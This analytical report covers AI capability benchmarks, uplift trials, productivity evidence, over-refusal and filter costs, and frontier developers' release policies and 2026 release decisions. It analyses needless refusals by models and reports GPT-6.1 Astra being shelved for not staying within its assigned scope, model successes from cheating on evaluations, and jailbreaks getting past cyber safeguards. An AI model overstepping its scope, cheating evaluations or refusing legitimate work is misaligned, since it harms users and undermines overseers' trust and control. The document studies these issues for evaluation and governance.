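The best-known conflict between a benchmark and an uplift trial is in virology. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, yet novices who could use o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without them. Averaging the two results would be a mistake because the benchmark measures how well a model answers virology questions, while the trial measures whether access to models helps novices do laboratory work.

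The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the laboratory trial's interval included a U of 2.6, so a substantial benefit is still possible. Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with access to models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Regular attenders may not be typical, but this result is a further reason not to treat the trial as proof that models are useless in a laboratory.

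Hong and colleagues suggest that any remaining gap arises because experts write the benchmark questions and use the correct technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on their computer tasks, where novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they reported being 100% confident.

If this explanation is correct, the same model could help a novice very little and a trained biologist a great deal, because the biologist can ask precise questions and discard bad advice. For a threat model about novices with a few weeks in a laboratory, the trial should count for more than the benchmark, because its participants were novices doing laboratory work. The trial provides almost no evidence about trained scientists, so the high benchmark score is still a reason for concern about their use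 of the model.

A model can also score low on a benchmark but provide clear uplift in a trial. The benchmark may not have tested one of the ways the model helped participants, such as breaking a long project into manageable steps. Once the team has ruled out chance and differences between the groups as explanations, it should believe the trial and look for a better benchmark.

Red-team results can also conflict with trial results. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak for M, but a large trial shows that novices gain almost nothing from its biology advice. The jailbreak is then a minor problem for biological misuse by novices. Before leaving it unfixed, the team should check whether the same technique also gets M to write attack code, since the trial measured only laboratory work.

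## Measuring benefits and the cost of safeguards

If the developer delays M or limits what it will answer, people lose whatever benefits it would have brought. The release team can't estimate that loss from M's score of 65% in biology, because the score measures only the model's output. A benefit is a change in somebody's work or life, so it also depends on whether people use the output, how long they spend checking it and what they would have done without it.

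### Tests of professional tasks

Some benchmarks come closer to measuring benefit by using tasks that people get paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task requires a product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compare the model's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

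Each task also has a dollar value, which is the estimated working time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. At $50 an hour, a seven-hour report is worth $350. This is the cost of producing the report, so a report that nobody reads would have the same value. If an expert needs two hours to check and correct the model's version, the saving is at most $250.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. On another test of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, it succeeded on 6.3% of projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test as 240 freelance projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. People judge whether a client would accept the result in place of the professional's.

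GDPval gives the model the full context and mostly requires office documents, while the Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation and 3D design. In one project, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. An automated judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice how crude the model was. That judge put GPT-5.5's overall success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate found by human evaluators.

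The top score on the index rose from 2.5% of projects completed when the test came out to 15.8% about eight months later. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on such tests, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job.

A newer model can score higher than an older one on general ability but lower on work tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index but about 45 Elo points lower on its version of GDPval, which rates models through head-to-head comparisons. That gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have done less work on each task.

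### Trials of people at work

A trial of people doing their jobs includes the time they spend checking and correcting AI output and waiting for it. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) restates this result in its account of a second trial.

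The 2025 result is out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

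Holding back a few tasks from an uplift trial can hide almost all of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will show no effect.

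METR has also estimated time savings without a control group. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven employees and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This method is much cheaper than a trial but has the same weakness as the graders' estimates for Mythos 5.2, since nobody did the work without AI. It also covers only tasks people chose to use an agent for.

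The time AI saves can differ widely from the value it adds. Someone might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard might not be worth much to them, and without AI they might never have built it. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. They reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. These answers are weak evidence of the effect's size, because the programmers in the first trial had misjudged even its direction.

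### Results in firms and science

Company output records cover far more people than a trial can, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier figure.

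That ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and got a main estimate of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which use only people who have not yet adopted AI as controls, give about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods miss gains that grow with practice. The same data can therefore produce figures from 1.14 to 2.09, so companies advertising their tools and sceptics could each quote the one that suits them.

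The developers do not seem to have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 to 61 lines. But spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer in nine months, and each reviewer handled twice as many requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. None of this shows what the additional code was worth, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

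Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, follow the work further, to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The combined effect of three generations of tools shrinks at each stage:

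| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages that still depend on people. If writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 74% as long (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2.8), which allows about 35% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, the number of releases would rise by only 67%.

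The effect on users may be smaller still. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but people did not use new apps more in the first three months after launch. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were low quality or people had not yet discovered them. They also note that their data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefit may be larger, and that the results may not apply to other fields.

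Output is even harder to value in science. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it also announced two results about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians can check whether the proofs are correct, but it may take years to find out how useful the results are. Counting papers would have the same problem as counting pull requests, because AI makes both easier to produce.

### One ability, two uses

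In cybersecurity, the same skill can help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI states that Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws can help defenders repair them and also calls for stronger safeguards. A test such as ExploitBench measures the ability but not the repairs. To measure the benefit, evaluators would have to count the flaws that defenders fixed before anyone exploited them, and weigh that count against the time defenders wasted on false reports.

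After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a repair, test it and get users to install it. Suppose M can find 100 flaws a month in a program whose maintainers can repair 20. The maintainers gain 20 repairs, but an attacker with M could find the same flaws and exploit the other 80. Giving defenders M early would help, but not much if they have too few people to make the repairs.

There is some field evidence that AI speeds up repairs. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times per developer, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. But most bugs are unrelated to security, and some of the fixes may have repaired faults in the new AI-written code. The experiment *Helpful or Harmful?*, in which people repair security flaws with and without a model, is a more direct way to measure a defensive benefit.

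In biology, a single trial can supply evidence of both benefit and harm. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices using AI models grew human cells about six days sooner. Growing human cells is also basic work in medical research, so a university could cite that result as a benefit. The expert teams that used Mythos 5.2 on viruses that infect bacteria were also doing legitimate science. Neither result shows that AI models help people develop treatments, care for patients or build weapons. A developer that dismisses a laboratory result as too remote from real harm can't fairly present the same result as evidence of medical benefit.

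### Measuring needless refusals

Safeguards reduce these benefits when they stop legitimate work. This is most visible in over-refusal, where a model refuses a legitimate request. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends that tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and it counts needless hedging as a failure too. The advice applies equally well here.

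Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A harmless equivalent would be asking how door locks work, how to choose a strong one, how to get into one's own house without a key, and how to get into a named neighbour's. A model that answers all four, or refuses all four, is reacting to the topic, not the risk. This approach is particularly relevant to cybersecurity, where they say most people who ask for help are developers, students and defenders. They argue that refusing to explain a common security tool protects nobody, since an attacker can turn to a more permissive model.

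Published improvements can be hard to judge without the underlying rate. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals, which could mean a fall from 20% to 11% or from 1% to 0.55%.

The number of prompts also matters. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 different prompts for a test with single messages. If a model refuses 10 of 1,000 legitimate requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%. For a product that receives a million legitimate requests, that is about 5,000 to 18,000 needless refusals. The rate will also be higher than in ordinary use if the prompts are deliberately similar to requests the model should refuse.

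Averaging the two failure rates equally into one score causes another problem, because it treats one percentage point of harmful compliance as being as bad as one point of over-refusal. A product may receive 100,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one, and a single harmful answer may do far more damage than a single refusal. Testers should publish both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

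### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose, again with invented figures, that M receives 1,000,000 requests and 10 of them are malicious. The developer adds a filter that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others.

Malicious requests stopped: 10 × 0.90 = 9

Legitimate requests refused: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 1,100 of the requests the filter blocks is malicious, even though the filter sounds accurate, because the base rate (the share of all requests that are malicious) is very low. A laboratory test with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate prompts would hide this problem, because about 99% of the prompts blocked in that test would be malicious.

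The filter may still be worth having. If each needless refusal wastes $5 worth of a user's time, the total cost is $50,000, or about $5,600 for every malicious request stopped. If one in a million malicious requests would otherwise lead to a disaster costing $10 billion, stopping each one prevents an average of $10,000 in damage, which is more than it costs. If the chance were one in ten million, the average would be $1,000 and the filter would cost more than it saved.

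This calculation assumes that the people the filter stops don't get the same help elsewhere. If half of them do, the filter prevents half as much damage, and in the more pessimistic case it would no longer be clearly worthwhile. A strict filter is therefore easiest to justify when the possible harm is enormous, other sources are poor and a refusal does the user little harm. Help with dangerous biology may meet these conditions, though everyday security questions generally don't.

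Even when the average is 1%, experts can also be refused far more often, because their ordinary questions look like an attacker's. Suppose biologists sent 20,000 of M's requests and received 9,000 of the 10,000 needless refusals. M would then needlessly refuse 45% of their requests, and many of them would probably stop using it. Their loss would far exceed $5 per refusal, because it would include all the work they no longer did with M. Refusal rates this high occurred in some of SecureBio's biology tests, although those questions were harder than most of a biologist's daily work and closer to what safeguards should refuse.

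A second, slower check on the blocked requests can reduce the number of legitimate requests refused. If it keeps blocking 90% of the malicious requests and lets through 95% of the legitimate ones, the system as a whole stops about 8 malicious requests and refuses about 500 legitimate ones. Compared with the first check alone, it stops one fewer malicious request and refuses 9,500 fewer legitimate ones. Exempting experts whose identity the developer has checked would prevent some of the remaining refusals.

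Safeguards on agents can also lower performance without causing any refusals. In Anthropic's Siren test, the additional protections lowered the performance of two models, and counting refusals would not have revealed the loss.

### Should benefit and risk share one scale?

The filter example measures both needless refusals and disasters in dollars. One argument for doing this more widely is that developers already trade one against the other. A company that accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, when it could have had 0.1% by catching fewer attackers, has implicitly put a price on the attacks. Stating that price lets outsiders dispute it and makes it easier to notice if the company is far stricter about one kind of harm than about another of the same size.

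The benefits and costs often fall on different people. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers submitted more code and reviewers had twice as much to check. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains. But He and colleagues found no significant difference by seniority among engineers, so it is unsettled who gains.

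Some people may lose their jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Companies may have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the true number could be higher or lower. A net total of benefits and harms would offset a lost salary with time of equal value saved for somebody else. It would also offset harm to the victims of an epidemic with benefits to other people, although the victims never agreed to the exchange.

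Measuring benefits in money also gives more weight to people who earn more. GDPval values tasks by wages and draws them from high-earning occupations done mostly on a computer. An hour saved for a lawyer therefore counts for more than an hour saved for a care worker, and physical work isn't counted.

Rare catastrophes are a more serious difficulty. The filter was worth having if the chance of catastrophe was one in a million but not if it was one in ten million, and no test of M can distinguish between the two. Benefits can be estimated from trials, with uncertainty intervals, while the estimate for a disaster may be little more than a guess, so their sum looks far more precise than it is. Leaving the disaster out would be worse, because that treats its probability as zero.

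A developer can avoid some of this by calculating how likely the disaster would have to be for the safeguard to break even. With the costs given above, M's filter reaches that point if about one in 1.8 million malicious requests would lead to the disaster ($10 billion ÷ $5,600). Experts may still disagree, but they only have to judge whether the true rate is likely to be higher or lower than that, which determines whether the filter is worth its cost.

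Developers also profit from the benefits they report. OpenAI created GDPval and uses it to present its own models. Customers pay for faster work, but many of the people a disaster would harm are not customers. Outside tests such as the Remote Labor Index reduce this conflict of interest, though their makers have interests too. Of the Index's makers, the Center for AI Safety campaigns on the risks of AI, and Scale sells tests to developers. A developer should at least hold claims about benefits and claims about risks to the same standard of proof. If it wants a randomized trial before it accepts that M helps attackers, it should not accept testimonials as proof that M helps doctors.

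Measuring benefits and harms on a common scale works best for frequent choices with limited consequences, such as how strictly to filter ordinary security questions. Wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed requests are then common enough to count, and the developer can correct a bad setting within weeks. For a harm that might happen once and kill many people, the break-even probability, at which expected harm equals expected benefit, is more useful than a net total. So is a list of who would gain from the release and who would bear the risk.

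## Making the release decision

Once M's team knows the break-even probability of a disaster, somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. At most frontier developers, that decision has five steps. The company's policy defines a capability threshold, and the team uses its tests to judge whether the model has reached it. If so, the policy calls for certain safeguards. A review group then checks the evidence and the safeguards, and senior executives approve or refuse the release.

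### From a test result to an approval

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, describes these steps. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of several severe risks, including cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of human control over a model. Before a release, it runs automated tests and compares the scores with thresholds it set in advance. A score below the threshold can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. If the score is above the threshold, the model may have reached one, and OpenAI gathers slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. The final finding is a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence.

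Suppose M's developer used the same rules. A model reaches Tier 2 in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. M outscored scientists on biology questions, and its trial gave an uplift ratio (U) of 2.0 with an interval from 0.8 to 5.0. These results neither show nor rule out that M has reached Tier 2. In this situation, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it. Under that practice, M would get the same safeguards as if its trial had been clearly positive.

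The team next assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and adds a safety margin. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model without further safeguards. If it is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

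The last requirement is easy to overlook and probably one of the most useful. M's justification would depend on 300 failed jailbreak attempts, so it would no longer hold if somebody published a universal jailbreak. A team that writes this down before the launch can also agree then to restrict M's biology answers if that happens, rather than starting the debate when paying customers are already using the product.

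### How the three main policies differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a capability level for models that help relatively unskilled people with biological weapons, but they define it differently. Google DeepMind's wording here comes from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Developer | Level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tier 2 | Give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
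| Anthropic | CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, so applying it requires estimating how many people would try to cause harm and how much damage they would do, which no test of a model can determine. OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions are closer to what an uplift trial measures, although people could easily disagree about what counts as "meaningful".

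OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline matters a lot. In M's trial, 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone and 20% with M. If a third group had used the best model already on the market, 18% might have succeeded. U would then be 2.0 against the internet but only 1.1 against that model. The first comparison is closer to OpenAI's definition, so M could reach Tier 2 while adding almost nothing to what anyone can already buy.

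This looks unreasonable for a single release but much more sensible for a series. If every developer compared its model only with the latest rival, each could truthfully report a U of 1.1, and seven such releases in a row would nearly double the success rate without anybody crossing a threshold. A fixed baseline prevents that, but it also means that M's safeguards inconvenience biologists even when an attacker could use the other model instead.

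Rivals' safeguards can also affect a company's own requirements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the measures may also depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

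Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company made "if-then" commitments to apply stricter protections if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. The third version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, is looser and separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi identifies flexibility as the basic principle of the new design, which also lets Anthropic consider how much risk it adds to the risk from its rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

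The reply is accurate, but a commitment that a company can drop when competitors ignore it gives the least protection when competition is most intense. The best argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful competitor take the lead. The strength of that argument depends on how much more careful the company is, which outsiders can't easily check.

At all three companies, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to sell the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

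Benefits have a small formal role in the release decision. OpenAI's test for accepting residual risk covers harm and safeguards but not the model's benefits. None of the three companies publishes a formula for weighing benefits against severe harm. Benefits can still influence the decision indirectly, for example when a company decides how much risk is acceptable or how strict to make a filter.

The policies also change often. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy on 2 April 2026, partly to clarify its threshold for AI research. In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which it had largely written in December 2023 and now described as outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

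### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also release each new frontier model with a public report that summarises their risk assessments and any part outside evaluators played. They must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

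OpenAI presents its governance framework as the document California requires. Its definition of severe harm includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But California doesn't set a capability threshold or require the state's approval for a release. It mostly makes companies keep the promises they choose to publish, so a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones.

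The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to define acceptable risk beforehand, to go ahead only if the model meets that standard, and to send a report on the model to the EU's regulator, the AI Office. The company still makes the first judgement about its own model, but the AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

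The US federal government has mostly left release decisions to the AI companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety.

### Amazon repairs a model

Amazon had a numerical rule for material uplift, and its trial found that level of uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then fixed the model and retested it. Fixing and retesting is the simplest way for a test to affect a release, and it avoids any argument about whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

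If the repaired model withholds the dangerous parts of its answers when testers repeat the original questions, this shows only that the repair works on those questions. To learn whether people still get material help from the model, the testers would have to run the trial again with new participants, which could take months. For a model close to release, repeating the original questions and adding a fresh round of red-teaming is probably a reasonable substitute, as long as the developer doesn't describe it as a measurement of uplift.

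The dispute here is about the finding itself, because the text of Amazon's paper supports only one of the two kinds of uplift that its rule requires. Amazon may therefore have repaired a model that had not crossed its threshold. If so, the mistake did little harm, since few customers need the kind of help the repair would remove. The numerical rule was also useful because outsiders could compare the verdict with it and notice a possible mismatch, which they couldn't have done with a holistic judgement.

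### OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, Critical, but still released it. The evidence for the rating included the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. A model reaches Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same standard for Tier 3.

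Under OpenAI's policy, a model's risk rating determines which safeguards it needs, and even the top rating doesn't necessarily prevent its release. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of users can use its strongest cyber functions.

OpenAI had also tightened its internal controls after the Hugging Face attack. Under the new rules, eWeek reported in August, staff stop a process unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it was false. OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

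A restricted release gives defenders a head start on the flaws Astra can find, but its safety depends on the restrictions working. In OpenAI's own tests, with the outer filters off, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreaks, so about one in twelve got through to a model with the highest danger rating. The filters should catch many of those, but testers have found universal jailbreaks in earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework shortly before the release, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Astra met the original standard or passed because the standard changed.

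Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given.

Restricting access to vetted customers wouldn't have solved this. Vetting keeps out people who want to misuse a model, but a model that exceeds its instructions can cause harm while working for an honest customer. That leaves retraining the model, limiting what it can access or withholding it. OpenAI released the next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

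The decision is some evidence that behaviour tests can stop a commercially important release. Judging how strict OpenAI was would require knowing how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped and what rate the company would have accepted.

### Anthropic releases one model in two forms

On 9 November, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Fable has cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 5.5 and passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

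The underlying model did better than its predecessors in tests in both fields. It solved 341 of 869 ExploitGym tasks, or 39%, and some of the others have no solution. In biology, expert teams got more done with it than with Opus 5.5, but Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2, the level for work that only rare experts can do. Anthropic also placed the model below its higher cyber level, which requires a model to conduct complete operations on its own, invent new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access.

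The reason for having two forms is easiest to see with M. M's filter needlessly refused 9,000 of the 20,000 requests that biologists sent. Suppose 2,000 biologists apply for a version without the filter, one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and the developer's checks catch half of those:

2,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.1 attackers

By comparison, if 100 attackers used the public version and each had a 63% chance of getting past the safeguards, about 63 would succeed. The vetted version would add very few to that number and would spare biologists most of the refusals.

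An attacker who passed the vetting for a looser version of M would be a trained biologist with unrestricted use of the model, whereas M's trial tested only novices. An attacker could also steal a vetted user's account. A developer that offers a looser version therefore needs good applicant checks, account security and monitoring, and it should test how much that version would help a skilled attacker.

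thezvi agrees with Anthropic about CB-2 but not with the way it reached the decision, because Anthropic never said what higher score would have crossed the line. He also points to noticeable slippage in some of the model's safeguard scores. Most of them remain very high, and he doesn't consider the decline worrying, but finds it odd that Anthropic allowed it.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

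Some thresholds concern how fast a company improves its models. If AI systems do more of the research, the next model arrives sooner. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that each round then leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting the threshold in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, though not necessarily all, and the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

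METR examined the pace from inside the company. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast scores rose before and since October 2025. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would mean they now rise by 19.

Several estimates are in circulation, and they measure slightly different things:

| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier pace |
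|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate from AECI scores, October 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same method with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Figure quoted by thezvi from the discussion of Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62–2.28) |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

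The 1.88 seems to be Anthropic's own estimate from the Mythos 5.2 system card, since METR published a different figure with a wider interval. Commentators can easily mistake it for METR's result because thezvi discusses it alongside METR's report.

The estimates depend heavily on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods. METR suggests that the figure is lower when the analysis includes all developers' models because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

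METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. The Indian Express reports that employees with Anthropic's most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and Anthropic's policy distinguishes productivity from progress. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

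Whether Anthropic counts as having reached the threshold of 2 depends on whether it must show that it has reached 2 or rule that out. The best estimate is 1.88, so it hasn't shown that it has reached 2. It can't rule it out either, because the interval extends to 2.28, and the ratio was 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated calculations. OpenAI assumes the worst when it can't rule out a threshold, and under that practice Anthropic would count as having reached 2.

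Anthropic initially put the acceleration below a factor of 2 in its public August report. It was less certain in the private version, where it wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Based on the later October findings, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appears to have been crossed already (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

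In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model itself was still below the threshold, but called this judgement uncertain. The next day, it filed an amended prospectus for its planned share sale. In a passage that both Zinner and thezvi quote, the company wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

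These statements don't contradict each other, because the policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. thezvi still thinks Mythos 5.2 should have counted. He suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay under 2, because METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. This is weak evidence for such a serious accusation, since versions of a model often differ for ordinary reasons, such as later training.

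It makes sense for an early warning to count expectations, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research has happened, and a company that waited for proof would prepare its safeguards too late. But the determination then rests on forecasts, and Anthropic hasn't published enough of them for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

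Meeting the threshold doesn't stop any release. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and doing more ambitious security research. It also aims to search for jailbreaks more effectively than all the outsiders it pays to do so combined. The policy recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

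### Should developers name the decisive result in advance?

In most of these cases, critics complain that nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows before the tests which result would cross the threshold. thezvi writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". He thinks most of its decisions have been good, but worries that each model will look only slightly more dangerous than the last until one is far over the threshold.

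Anthropic's argument about its models' alignment shows how this could happen. For each new model, it updates an earlier argument claim by claim. For Mythos 5.2, it accepted that greater ability had weakened some of the claims but thought the conclusions still had more support than they needed. If each release weakened such an argument by 5%, no single change would look important, but after ten releases only about 60% of the original strength would remain (0.95^10). A developer could guard against this by occasionally rebuilding the argument from scratch, preferably with people who didn't write the first one.

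Developers have good reasons not to let a single number decide a release. A leaked test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, and a flawed grader can make it look more or less dangerous. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by half when reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. A company that knew the exact limit could also train or test its model to score just below it. Rules also go out of date as models change. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were mainly chatbots, but they now browse the web, run code and use computers without supervision.

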